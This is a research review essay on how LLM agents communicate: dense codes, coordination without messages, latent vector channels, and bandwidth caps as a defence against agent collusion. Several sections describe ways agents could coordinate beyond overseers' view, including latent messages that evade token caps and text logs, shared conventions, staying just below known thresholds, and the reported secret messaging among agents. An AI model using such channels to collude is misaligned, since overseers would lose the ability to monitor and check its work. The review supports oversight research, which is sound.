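Nobody seems to have given stronger models this exact problem, but two studies from November 2026 test parts of it. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) tested whether a model can read a dense code that relies on a shared order. One agent held a table of yes-or-no entries, and another needed a single entry but could not tell the first which one. When the first agent labelled each entry it sent, as in "E017=1", and could send at most 64 tokens, the answer was right in 74 of 100 cases. When a program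 left out the labels and packed the entries into digits in an agreed order, Qwen3.5-27B answered all 50 sampled cases correctly.

The model needed more reasoning to read the denser message. A table of 1,024 entries fitted into 256 tokens, but the model found the right entry in only 22 of 25 cases. With eight times as many reasoning tokens, it found the right entry in all 25. Limiting messages may therefore have less effect if agents have no limit on their reasoning.

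The agents needed far less channel capacity when the second agent could first ask for the entry it needed. For a table of 64 entries, the question takes 6 bits and the answer takes 1, compared with 64 bits for sending the whole table. Both Qwen models answered all 100 cases correctly this way.

Chu and Shen supplied the code, so their experiment doesn't tell us whether models would think of one. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested whether models choose the same code without discussing it. Their game also uses a light bulb. Alice sees a cat or a dog and can turn on a light for Bob or leave it off. If Bob names the animal correctly, the team earns 10 points, and if he gets it wrong it loses 10. Alice can also pay 5 points to let Bob see the animal, which guarantees a total of 5. If p is the probability that both have the same code in mind,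 signalling is the better choice only if

10p − 10(1 − p) > 5,

which means that p must be above 75 percent.

Five leading models each wrote programs to play both roles. A program averaged 9.75 points when paired with itself, but programs by different models averaged −0.5 when paired. Many models put the cat before the dog, but they differed on the light. Some put "on" first, while others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1. In a similar game, players matched cards numbered 1 and 2 to actions called A and C. Only one order was obvious in that game, and programs by different models averaged 9.5 points out of 10.

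The rank code also relies on an order. The order of the list in the instructions and the sequence AA, AB, BA, BB are both fairly obvious choices, so two strong models that both used a rank code might well agree on the details, but it is less clear that both would come up with such a code.

More capable models were not consistently better at judging whether they shared a code with their partner. Claude Opus 5 chose the safe option 74 percent of the time with high reasoning effort and never with low effort. GPT-5.6 Sol chose it at most 11 percent of the time, while the older GPT-5.2 chose it about 75 percent of the time. GPT-5.2 did worse when told that its partner was an identical copy. As Alice, it then turned the light on almost every time, whichever animal it saw, so Bob could not learn from the light which animal it was.

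Models did much better when they could learn from feedback. In a ten-round version with a maximum of 100 points, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 96 when playing with a copy of itself, and GPT-5.2 averaged 83. A pair that guesses at random in the first round and makes no mistakes afterwards would average 90. Hayler and colleagues also scrambled the signals at the start of each game, so that no code chosen in advance could work. The best approach is then for Bob to pass in the first round, which earns half a point, and use what he learns to win the other nine. This earns 90.5 points, and Gemini 3 Pro's programs averaged the same score.

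A short instruction not to rely on arbitrary conventions stopped the signalling. Given this instruction, both Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 took the safe option in every round of the unscrambled game and scored 50, although they still had the one-bit channel and had already shown that they could use it.

Strong models can therefore read a dense code and, with feedback, quickly agree on a simple one. They would probably manage the rank code if the record showed the candidates or if someone suggested the idea. There is no good evidence yet that two of them would arrive at it on their own.

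### Shorter messages and invented words

Language models sometimes invent words when their messages must be short. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) had models describe one of ten images to a partner that saw the same ten in a different order. When the limit dropped from 100 words to one, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 97 to 78 percent with pictures of flags and from 95 to 50 percent with computer-generated shapes.

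A single English word can carry more than the 3.3 bits needed to pick one of ten images, so the channel had enough capacity, but English often had no single word that suited an image. When limited to one word, GPT-4o invented between 14 and 64 percent of its words, depending on the type of image. Some, like "Surfdog", are easy to understand, while others, like "Zylo", are not. When allowed two or more words, it invented almost none. When GPT-4o was asked to create a concise language, its success with flags rose from 79 to 89 percent for descriptions of about ten characters.

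Without pressure to be brief, language models tend not to compress their messages. People who repeatedly describe the same pictures to each other gradually shorten their descriptions, but according to *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2025), language-model agents keep writing them out in full. Training can change this. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025), a model trained for both success and brevity shortened its messages by 41 percent over a game with human listeners, while its success rose by 16 percent. Training for brevity alone shortened the messages but made them harder to understand. In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025), models also got better at forming this kind of shorthand after training on examples from human conversations.

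Agents can lose distinctions between messages even when the channel has ample capacity. In *Searching for Structure*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef (2024) gave pairs of Llama 3 70B agents made-up words for 15 objects from a set of 27. Telling 27 objects apart takes 4.8 bits, and the words could carry about 21 bits because they had two to four syllables, drawn from 40 possible syllables. The words became more systematic as the agents used them. But when the researchers passed a language from one pair to the next, it became easier to learn and sometimes lost distinctions between objects.

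These agents also had more trouble producing words than recognising them. They picked the right word for an object 97 percent of the time but wrote it correctly only 45 percent of the time, even though the word was in their instructions. In Talebirad and colleagues' game, too, ambiguous senders limited the pairs' performance more than receivers did.

### Agreeing without a message

Agents built from the same language model may already prefer the same convention. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired agents at random from a group of 24. Each agent in a pair chose a name from a list, and both gained points if their choices matched. The agents remembered only their last five interactions and did not know they belonged to a group, yet the whole group settled on one name, as did groups of 200.

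The agents still reached agreement when the list grew from 10 names to 26. Specifying one of 26 equally likely names takes 4.7 bits. But when the agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, nearly all of them chose "A" from the start, so they hardly needed to exchange any information.

With other lists, the agents had no clear preference at first but developed one as they played. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) summarises a follow-up by Flint and colleagues that used simulated agents to imitate the models' choices between two words. Above a certain group size, every group that reached agreement settled on the same word. Agents that know the model well enough to predict that word could use it without negotiating.

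*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared twelve models in a similar game. Two never formed a convention, and the other ten formed one between 2 and 28 times faster than simple simulated agents that start without preferences.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that Ashery and colleagues' results can't be distinguished from those of models that had already seen this well-known game in their training data. If so, the agents may not have invented anything. But a convention learned in training coordinates agents just as well as an invented one, and a bandwidth limit doesn't stop them from using it.

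## Language models that exchange internal states instead of text

A language model computes with long lists of numbers, called vectors, and converts the result into a token at each step. An agent that receives a text message has to turn the tokens back into vectors before it can use them. Since 2023, researchers have been developing ways to skip the text and pass the vectors directly, which they call latent communication. They mainly aim to save time and computation and to keep information that text leaves out. A vector can also carry much more information than a token.

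### Bits per token and bits per vector

A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most log2(128,000) ≈ 17 bits. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits, as many as about 3,860 tokens can carry.

The second figure is a poor guide to how much a receiver can learn from a vector, because the receiving model can't distinguish most of the possible values. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much a model can extract. They placed a single vector in front of the input to Llama 3.1 8B and, keeping the model fixed, adjusted the vector's numbers until the model reproduced a chosen text. One vector could hold up to 1,568 tokens from a book. The vector supplied about 4,900 bits, or 7 percent of its nominal size, and the model's ability to predict English supplied the rest of the information needed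 to reproduce the text. With random words, the limit fell to 792 tokens, but the vector still supplied about 4,500 bits.

Kuratov and colleagues had to search for a new vector for every text, which takes far more computation than writing a message. They report that encoders trained to compress a text in a single pass typically fit no more than about ten tokens into each vector without loss, and ten tokens carry at most 170 bits.

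The text the sender has read also limits how much information its internal states can carry. A model computes these states from its text, so after 100 tokens they can contain at most 1,700 bits about that text, however many numbers they consist of. If the receiver runs the same model and has the same text, it can compute the states itself and learns nothing from receiving them. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of latent communication, argues that writing a token discards the alternatives the sender considered and their probabilities. The receiver loses information this way if the sender has seen something it hasn't. Otherwise, a receiver running the same model could recompute the alternatives and their probabilities.

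### What the two models need

The survey covers 18 works and sorts them by what the sender passes on.

An agent can send a hidden state, the vector that a layer of the model produces for a token. The receiver can add it to its own hidden state or read it as extra input. This is easiest if both agents run the same model. Different models may use vectors of different lengths, and even when the lengths match, the same vector can mean different things in each model. *From Recursion to Convolution* (2026) therefore relies on learned mappings between models. *StateBridge* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids training by calculating a transformation, roughly a rotation, that aligns the sender's hidden states with the receiver's inputs. It scored best or tied for best in 22 of 26 combinations of model and task.

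The sender can also pass its attention cache. As a model reads, each layer stores keys and values for every token so that the model can use them when processing later tokens. With a copy of this cache, the receiver can continue as if it had read the sender's text. Half of the works in the survey use caches, which are also the largest option. For Llama 3.1 8B, a cache needs about a million bits per token, or 131 megabytes for 1,000 tokens. The two models normally need the same layers and dimensions, and the receiver has to keep track of each token's position. The Cache-to-Cache method trains an extra network to merge the caches of different models.

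Liu gives a condition for when a transfer saves time:

time saved > set-up time + S/B + time to align and insert the data,

where S is the size of the data and B is the speed of the connection. Over a one-gigabit link, the 131 megabytes take about a second to arrive. The text would fit into a few kilobytes, so the receiver might do better to reread it.

Agents can also learn to produce a few compact vectors for each other. This usually requires training the agents or adding trained components between them. Vision Wormhole, for example, sends vectors through the part of a model that normally handles images. Each model learns the same format, so it doesn't need a separate translator for every partner. *Thought Blocks* (2026) trains an added component to write cache entries directly, and only the final answer appears as text.

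All these methods need access to both models' internals, and 12 of the 18 works assume that both agents run the same model. Developers who can reach a model only through a text interface can't use these methods. A company that runs many copies of its own model can easily meet both conditions.

### Six vectors and an answer

*HyLaT* (Mou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides each message between vectors and text. An agent puts its reasoning into six vectors and then writes its answer in a few words. It produces the vectors by feeding its last hidden state back in as its next input six times, without choosing a token.

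Training has two stages. In the first, a single model learns from questions that come with a written explanation and a short answer. It processes each question twice, once with the explanation in words and once with six vectors in its place. Training minimises

L(hybrid) + L(text) + 20 × L(align).

L(hybrid) is the error in the answer that follows the vectors, and L(text) is the error in the written explanation and answer. L(align) measures the difference between the model's internal states in the two versions just before it answers. Minimizing L(align) trains the vectors to carry the content of the explanation. But it compares the versions only at that one point, so the vectors can lose details that don't affect the answer.

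In the second stage, pairs of agents train on two-round discussions in which each has to read the other's vectors. In some, they correct a wrong first answer, and in others, they split a question into parts. Without this stage, accuracy fell from 57.8 to 43.6 percent, and 22 percent of outputs had formatting errors.

In the main test, three agents discussed questions from eight datasets over two rounds. The table compares them with agents that trained on the same data but wrote everything in text. Accuracy is averaged over the datasets.

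| Model | Accuracy, text | Accuracy, HyLaT | Tokens per question, text | Tokens per question, HyLaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.4% | 57.8% | 505 | 72 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68.1% | 70.2% | 749 | 72 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 55.8% | 56.7% | 545 | 66 |

With the smallest model, a discussion took 1.5 seconds instead of 5.5. HyLaT's average score with this model depends heavily on one dataset about social situations, where it led by 6 points; it trailed by an average of 1.5 points on the other seven. The comparison also doesn't include a trained agent working alone, so it is hard to tell how much any of these teams gained from communicating.

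The 72-token count seems to treat each vector as one token. Three agents send two messages each, so a message averages 12 tokens, which fits six vectors and about six ordinary tokens. For Llama 3.2 1B, a vector has 2,048 numbers, or 32,768 bits at the 16-bit precision used in training. The 36 vectors in a discussion therefore have a nominal size of about 1.2 million bits, while 505 text tokens carry at most 8,600 bits. The number of tokens fell by 86 percent, but the nominal size of the messages rose about 137-fold.

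The agents probably use little of that capacity. Mou and colleagues found that two directions accounted for 70.5 percent of the variation among the vectors, which clustered by the dataset each question came from. Smaller differences in other directions could still carry detail, as they could in the StarCraft teams that sent exact means.

### Whether the receiver uses the message

A team may do better with a latent channel even if the receiver ignores most of what the sender knows. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, tested this by giving the receiver a message that the sender had produced for a different question of the same kind. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the correct message raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 15 percentage points over no message, and the wrong one raised it by 8.3. With Qwen3-8B, the gains were 10 and 8.1 points. Most of the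 larger model's gain therefore did not depend on receiving the message for the right question. These tests used only 60 and 40 problems, so the exact split is uncertain.

The content matters more when the receiver lacks a necessary fact. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) split two facts between two agents that used diffusion language models, which repeatedly revise a whole answer. The sender passed four vectors to the receiver, which was right 80.8 percent of the time with the correct message and 46.8 percent with a message from another example. Some of that drop may come from the wrong message misleading the receiver, but the drop is too large for the content to be irrelevant.

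Denser messages don't reliably lead to better decisions. In *Beyond Final Accuracy*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) had agents answer questions alone and then revise their answers after receiving another agent's message. On medical questions, Qwen3-4B agents that read the sender's full reasoning in text corrected 80 percent of their mistakes when the sender was right, but kept only 42 percent of their correct answers when the sender was wrong. Agents that received hidden states through StateBridge corrected 54 percent and kept 72 percent. Estimated overall accuracy was about 71 percent with either kind of message and 70 percent with none.

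### Sending less text

Developers can also save bandwidth by sending only part of what agents write. In *BANDMAS* (Dong and Lin, 2026), several agents each read one source and write a short report with four fields: a claim, the evidence for it, any uncertainty, and any request for information. The system splits the reports into these fields and sends the most valuable ones, up to a byte limit, to the agent that writes the final answer.

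To estimate what a field is worth, Dong and Lin reran the final agent on practice questions with different fields present. They defined a field's value as

½ × [(score with this field alone − score with nothing) + (score with every field − score with every field but this one)].

Both parts are necessary because, if two fields contain the same evidence, removing either makes no difference, even though each is useful alone. A simple predictor then learned to estimate the value from features such as the field's type and length, because the system can't rerun the final agent each time it decides what to send.

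| Task | Bytes saved | Score, everything sent | Score, BANDMAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking scientific claims | 64.2% | 0.617 | 0.679 |
| Combining two or more sources | 77.3% | 0.273 | 0.290 |
| Combining many sources | 53.2% | 0.219 | 0.234 |

The scores rose slightly, although in the last two tasks the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Many fields could be cut because between 51 and 59 percent had no measurable effect on the practice questions, and another 5 to 14 percent made the results worse.

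The final agent received about 1,000 bytes per question in the second task and 2,000 in the third, less than the 8,192 bytes in a single vector of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers. Every field that BANDMAS sends also remains readable and carries a label linking it to its original message. However, the reading agents still have to write their full reports, so the method doesn't save the work of producing them, and the final agent ran at most 11 percent faster.

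Other ways of shortening text had mixed results in Mou and colleagues' tests with the smallest model and no extra training. EcoLANG, which gives agents rules for writing concisely, used 23 percent fewer tokens than ordinary discussion and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. Telling agents to use structured formats such as computer code increased token use by 38 percent.

### What a token cap misses

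Suppose an overseer caps messages at 12 tokens. A text message could then carry at most 204 bits. If each vector counts as one token, a HyLaT message with a nominal size of almost 200,000 bits would also meet the cap. A cap on the number of messages would restrict information even less, since one message could contain an entire attention cache. Limiting the trained teams' messages by numbers but not by bits left a similar gap.

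An overseer could instead count bits and round each number to fewer bits, but even at one bit per number, a vector of 4,096 numbers can hold as many bits as 241 tokens. Moderate rounding might also hardly affect the agents, since one method already compresses caches five- to sixfold with negligible loss of accuracy, according to Liu. A vector's nominal size is still a valid upper limit on what it can convey, but that limit is usually too high to rule out much.

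The readable record also shrinks. With the smallest model, the text-trained agents wrote about 84 tokens per message, and HyLaT's agents wrote about six. Someone reading HyLaT's log would see each agent's answer but not the reasons that persuaded the others. The visible text may also fail to reveal problems in the hidden part. Liu cites a 2026 study by Brito and Baquero in which checks of the text alone could miss tampering with the cache.

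### Logging and decoding vectors

Latent messages can be logged, and HyLaT's six vectors take up only about 25 kilobytes. An overseer who has the receiving model can rerun it with a logged message removed or swapped, as Zhang and Emu did. This can show whether the message affected the outcome, but not what it meant.

Some vectors can also be decoded into text. Kuratov and colleagues stored texts in vectors that make a model write those texts out, so anyone who has the model can recover them. The newsletter Turing Post describes Soft Thinking, a single-model method that blends the vectors of several likely words. Such a blend can be turned back into text, whereas an ordinary hidden state has no direct translation. Mou and colleagues say that decoding HyLaT's vectors remains very difficult.

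*RealGuard* (2026) trains a decoder to explain the decisions of a safety filter that reasons in hidden states. When someone wants to audit a decision, the decoder writes an explanation in about a quarter of a second, compared with more than a second for two filters that generate explanations as text. The decoder also reads the conversation that the filter judged, so a plausible explanation may come partly from the conversation. The hidden states improved the explanations, which suggests that the decoder gets some information from them. This result may not extend to messages between agents, which could be about anything, because a filter only chooses among a few labels.

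### What is in use

Most published latent methods are still at the research stage. The experiments with HyLaT, message swapping and revised answers all used models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. HyLaT also doesn't work with vLLM, a popular program for running language models efficiently. The survey reports speed-ups of 2 to 24 times across several methods, but the tests differ too much to compare. Liu concludes that latent channels are not generally better than text.

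Reusing caches is closer to everyday engineering. DroidSpeak, which Zhang and Emu mention, lets related models share the cache for a prompt so that each doesn't have to process it from scratch. The cached vectors replace repeated computation on a text that people can still read, so a log of that text still covers what the agents were told.

Agents from different developers mostly communicate through text and structured data. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) examined nine open-source protocols, including Anthropic's MCP, which connects models to tools, and Google's A2A, which connects agents to each other. It classified all nine as carrying conversation, structured data, files or a combination of these. A file could contain vectors, but they would be useful only to an agent with a compatible model. HyLaT's agents can work with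 ordinary text agents because they still write their answers in words.

It is harder to know what companies do inside their own systems. An undated forum post, *What is neuralese?*, says that no publicly available model is known to reason by feeding vectors back to itself instead of words. This concerns a model's own reasoning, so it doesn't rule out private use of vectors between agents. *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that, all else equal, developers prefer designs that need written reasoning until other ways of inspecting models provide similar insight. *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, refers to the organisation's proposal that companies disclose how far their designs allow latent reasoning and communication. Without such disclosure, outsiders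 may be unable to tell whether two copies of a company's model are exchanging text or vectors.

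## Limiting bandwidth as a safety measure

Most of the experiments so far limited bandwidth to study how agents learn or to save money. Some researchers have suggested limiting what AI agents can send each other as a way to stop them from colluding, which means cooperating in ways that the people responsible for them don't want.

### Who has proposed it

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) examines how governments deal with collusion between companies and how each method might apply to AI agents. Some of these methods restrict communication. In an open auction, bidders can signal to each other through their bids and immediately punish anyone who breaks an agreement, so competition specialists often recommend sealed bids. In 2016, the European Commission found that container shipping companies were signalling future price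 rises through public announcements. It made them stop publishing non-binding price intentions instead of fining them.

For AI agents, Idowu and colleagues suggest one-shot interactions, in which each agent acts without seeing what the others are doing. They also suggest message formats that hold only the information the task requires, and limits or filters on free-form messages. An agent caught colluding could lose its communication channels.

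In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues (2025) explain that collusion matters because many safety plans for advanced AI, such as having one system check another's work, assume that the systems won't cooperate with each other. They suggest monitoring and constraining messages between language models, for instance by requiring natural language, but they doubt that this would be enough.

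*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) addresses a different danger, that many limited agents could combine their skills into a system far more capable than any of them. It proposes firewalls between groups of agents. For example, an agent that runs code could contact an agent that holds data only through a slow, monitored gateway. It also proposes a tiny tax on every interaction between agents, rate limits for agents whose activity suddenly increases, and a general slowdown in an emergency.

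In September 2026, when US legislators introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI, Senator Sanders's office said that over 1,000 of OpenAI's agents had found their own way onto the internet and sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages. If the agents used a route they had found themselves, a bandwidth cap on their official channel would not have affected those messages.

No rule or standard from 2026 appears to cap how much agents can send each other. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced the government's January guidance on deploying agents responsibly. The US standards agency NIST has started an initiative on AI agents. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the initiative's themes include agents' identities and permissions, testing, and protocols that let agents from different companies work together. Such protocols would make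 it easier for agents to communicate.

### The thresholds of 1985

The researchers' proposals don't specify how many bits agents should be able to exchange. The US Defense Department set numbers for a related problem in 1985, in its criteria for judging whether a computer was secure enough for classified information. The problem was covert channels, which let a program pass on information in violation of the system's security policy. A program with access to secrets could signal to a program without access by changing how quickly the computer responds to it.

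*A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a chapter of the criteria, classifies bandwidth above 100 bits per second as high because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It describes bandwidth below 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings. It also recommends that administrators be able to audit, where possible, any channel that may carry more than one bit in ten seconds.

The department tolerated some leakage because many slow channels were built deep into the design of computers. Reducing a channel's rate below a certain point also often slowed the computer for legitimate users.

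One bit per second is enough to send a random 20-digit password in just over a minute. But it would allow a language-model agent to send only about 5,000 tokens a day, because a token can carry 17 bits. Designers can't copy the 1985 thresholds directly, because those applied to leaks on top of a computer's legitimate traffic, while a cap on AI agents would apply to the legitimate traffic itself.

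A rate is also the wrong measure if the secret is short, as Moskowitz and Kang argued in *Covert Channels* (1994). They imagine a channel that takes 1 tick of a clock to send its first bit, 2 ticks for the second, 4 for the third, and so on. Sending n bits takes 2^n − 1 ticks, so in the long run the capacity per tick is

lim n/(2^n − 1) = 0.

Yet in 15 ticks this channel delivers four bits without error, enough to choose one of 16 plans. Moskowitz and Kang therefore recommend also asking whether a channel can deliver a message of a given length within a given time and with a given accuracy.

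The *Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* distinguishes systems that a small, fixed leak would compromise from systems that only a fast, continuous leak would compromise. A rate limit can protect against a continuous leak, but a designer has to limit the total number of bits leaked to protect a short secret.

### The argument for a cap

The case for a cap has three steps:

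1. If one agent learns something new and another is to act on it, information has to pass between them.
2. The capacity of the channel limits how much information can pass.
3. No code can exceed that capacity.

Let X be what only the sender knows, M everything the receiver gets from the sender, and A what the receiver does. If the cap allows k bits in total, then

I(X; A) ≤ I(X; M) ≤ k.

No code can exceed a channel's capacity. This is a theorem, so it holds however intelligent the agents are. For example, if the sender has found a random 20-digit password but the cap allows only 40 bits, the receiver has at best one chance in 91 million of getting the password right on the first attempt.

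A cap of k bits limits what the agents can pass only if it covers every route between them, including their visible actions, and the receiver has no other way to get the missing information. For example, if a 46-bit cap leaves about 1.4 million possible passwords, a receiver that can keep trying them will find the right one, so the overseer also needs to limit the number of attempts.

Agents only have to exchange information they don't already share. If they share a list of plans, they need only enough bits to choose one, and copies of the same model may make the same choice without communicating. Hammond and colleagues note that a common cause can correlate agents' decisions, as can explicit communication.

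Pricing software already seems to coordinate without messages. Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation by Calvano and colleagues in which independent algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating directly. Hammond and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, which began to adopt adaptive pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Adoption raised profit margins by 28 percent in markets with two competitors. These algorithms can respond to competitors' prices, so capping messages would not stop this coordination.

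The table shows how long different kinds of coordination would take at one bit per second.

| What the agents do | Bits needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the weights of a model with 8 billion parameters, at 16 bits each | 128 billion | about 4,000 years |
| Pass on a random one-megabyte file | 8 million | 93 days |
| Pass on a random 20-digit password | about 66 | just over a minute |
| Choose one of 1,024 shared plans | 10 | 10 seconds |
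| Signal the start of a shared plan | 1 | 1 second |
| Make the same choice as an identical copy | 0 | none |

A bandwidth cap is most useful against large transfers. It can also hinder agents when something happens that their shared plans don't cover, because the agent that notices has to describe it to the others. It does little to stop agents from carrying out a plan they already share.

### Lost performance

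Idowu and colleagues consider lost efficiency the main problem with limiting communication, since the limits also hinder legitimate cooperation. In *Beyond Reward Suppression* (2026), agents choose their messages from 32 symbols, which carry 5 bits each. The paper warns that a vocabulary this small may hurt performance in tasks that require a lot of communication, such as controlling a robot's continuous movements.

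Like the teams trained to communicate economically, agents can often manage while sending much less than they normally do. *SANEmerg* (2026) describes a filter that discards the least relevant parts of a message when bandwidth falls, so agents can adapt to a new limit without retraining.

Agents that communicate well under a bandwidth cap are harder to restrain with one. If their reward came to depend on unwanted coordination, a filter that learned which information mattered for that reward would preserve the information they needed to coordinate.

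A bandwidth cap can allow legitimate work and prevent unwanted coordination only if the work needs fewer bits than the coordination, and often it needs more. Even after BANDMAS removed the less useful text, its final agent received about 8,000 bits per question in one task, enough to carry about 120 random 20-digit passwords.

Idowu and colleagues also warn that restricting communication could make it harder for agents to report collusion. A designer could avoid this by giving each agent a separate, uncapped channel to the overseer.

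### Unreadable messages

A tight cap can push agents towards codes that people can't easily read, as in some of the earlier experiments. *Beyond Reward Suppression* adds that agents may learn to obscure what their symbols mean even with a limited vocabulary.

A limit on the number of bits agents can send holds whether or not anyone can read their messages. If the limit is too low for the unwanted coordination, the overseer doesn't need to understand the agents' code. But if legitimate work requires a higher limit, the overseer has to rely partly on reading the messages, and a tight limit makes them harder to read. It may then be safer to allow enough bits for plain sentences.

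### Counting the wrong thing

Under a limit on the number of interactions, a one-word reply counts the same as a long document. Neither this limit nor a limit on tokens bounds information unless it also counts bits.

*Distributional AGI Safety* also expects advanced agents to stay just below fixed thresholds, for example by spreading out bursts of activity, so it recommends changing the thresholds and keeping them secret. This makes sense for an alarm, which agents could avoid setting off if they knew what triggered it. A hard cap, however, is meant to keep agents below the limit, so it doesn't matter whether they know the limit if it is low enough and covers every route.

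Limiting every route through which agents can communicate may mean limiting their actions too. A seller that can set any price from €1.00 to €2.00 in whole cents has 101 options, or about 6.7 bits. With ten-cent steps, it has 11 options, or about 3.5 bits. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Cartea and colleagues showing that coarser price steps can obstruct collusion. But the smaller number of bits may not be the reason, because coarser steps also change how much a seller gains by undercutting a rival.

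### Agents with conflicting aims

*Agents That Model Agents* (Chergui, Fernández-Martínez and colleagues, 2026) argues that conflicting aims hinder communication more than limited bandwidth does among language-model agents running mobile phone networks. The argument relies on a 1982 result by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel about cheap talk, meaning messages that take no money or effort to send and that the receiver can't check.

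Suppose one agent can see how busy a phone mast is, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely. A second agent wants to set the mast's power to the same level, but the first always wants the power 0.1 higher. If the second agent trusted exact reports, the first would benefit from adding 0.1 to them, so the second would have no reason to believe them.

The first agent can still credibly report whether the level is above or below 0.3. The second then sets the power to 0.15 for "low" or 0.65 for "high", the middle of each range. If the level is exactly 0.3, the first agent wants a power of 0.4, halfway between the two settings. It prefers the lower setting when the level is below 0.3 and the higher one when it is above, so it never gains by lying.

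If Δ is the difference between the settings the two agents prefer, the largest number of messages the sender can credibly use is

N(Δ) = ⌈−½ + ½√(1 + 2/Δ)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The messages then carry at most log2 N(Δ) bits.

| Difference in aims (Δ) | Credible messages | Bits, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 22 | 4.5 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 2.8 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 |

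A wider channel would not help these agents. Hammond and colleagues likewise expect that, as AI systems become more capable, incentives to keep information private will limit communication more than a lack of space or time will.

But this limit applies when the agents' aims conflict with each other. An overseer has more reason to worry about agents that share aims with each other but not with the overseer. As Δ approaches zero, the number of credible messages grows without bound, so bandwidth is the only restriction left. Copies of one model working towards the same goal could easily be in this position.

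The formula also assumes a single exchange. Agents that meet repeatedly may be able to punish lies, which could make more detailed messages credible. Chergui and colleagues report that usable capacity fell to zero at the predicted point in their case study. However, they consider it an open problem to adapt the theory to language models, which are not perfectly rational.

An overseer could deliberately create conflicting aims among agents. Idowu and colleagues suggest paying agents a bounty for reporting collusion, if someone verifies the report. They warn that agents might learn to file false reports against competitors, or take turns colluding and reporting each other to collect the bounty.

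### Fixed message formats

A fixed format also limits bandwidth. A form with 4 possible statuses, 64 items and 4 levels of urgency carries at most 2 + 6 + 2 = 10 bits. Unlike a plain 10-bit cap, the form gives every entry a stated meaning, so the overseer can check whether the entries are true.

This check can limit what the agents can coordinate on. A sender could use ten freely chosen bits to pick a shared plan. But if the facts determine every entry and the overseer rejects false ones, the sender can only report the facts. It can't use the form to choose a plan, except perhaps by varying when it sends the form. If the overseer can verify the status and the item but not the urgency, the sender can freely choose only the 2 urgency bits.

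Many tasks don't fit into a form and need free text, which gives much weaker protection because ordinary-looking messages can carry extra content.

### Added noise

Noise lowers capacity, but it can also disrupt legitimate work. Moskowitz and Kang analysed a database in which an update goes through only if all 15 users agree. One user with access to secrets can leak a bit to the user requesting the update by either agreeing or refusing. The system can add noise by making each user refuse at random with probability p.

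Each legitimate attempt at the update succeeds with probability (1 − p)^15, so the update takes 1/(1 − p)^15 attempts on average. The next table compares this with the leak's capacity.

| Chance of a random refusal | Capacity of the leak, bits per attempt | Attempts per legitimate update |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.33 | 2.2 |
| 10% | 0.15 | 4.9 |
| 20% | 0.03 | 28 |

Refusing 20 percent of the time cuts the leak by 97 percent, but makes legitimate updates take 28 times as many attempts.

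Moskowitz and Kang's "pump" is a better solution for leaks through timing. It stores messages on their way to a high-security recipient and confirms to the sender that they have arrived. It delays each confirmation by a random amount that depends partly on how quickly recipients have been responding. This makes it hard for a recipient to leak information through the timing of its replies, and performance doesn't suffer if both sides work at about the same speed. A gateway between AI agents could similarly disguise timing, but it would not change what the messages contain.

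### Separate training

Training agents separately reduces what they have in common. Idowu and colleagues recommend mixing models with different designs, training methods and developers, because agents built from the same model are more likely to settle on the same choice without discussion. They cite a 2025 study by Keppo and colleagues in which using more agents and more varied algorithms reduced collusion among language-model agents.

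Separate training also makes a bandwidth cap more effective, because agents with less in common have to send more information to coordinate. But separate training doesn't remove conventions that any capable model would arrive at independently, such as matching 1 and 2 to A and C in Hayler and colleagues' card game. Agents can also agree on a new code over several rounds, which is a reason to combine separate training with one-shot interactions.

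Idowu and colleagues also suggest regularly replacing agents or changing their partners, so that newcomers disrupt any collusion. This could backfire if the agents continue to learn, because regular replacement favours codes that are easy to pick up. Such codes would be easier for an overseer to read, but new agents could also join the collusion sooner.

When agents coordinate without sending messages, an overseer may have to respond to the results. Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation by Chica and colleagues that penalised pricing agents for charging more than the market average. Collusion fell close to zero as the penalty increased. An overseer can use this approach without finding the channel, but must know what the agents would have done without colluding, which may be unclear in new applications.
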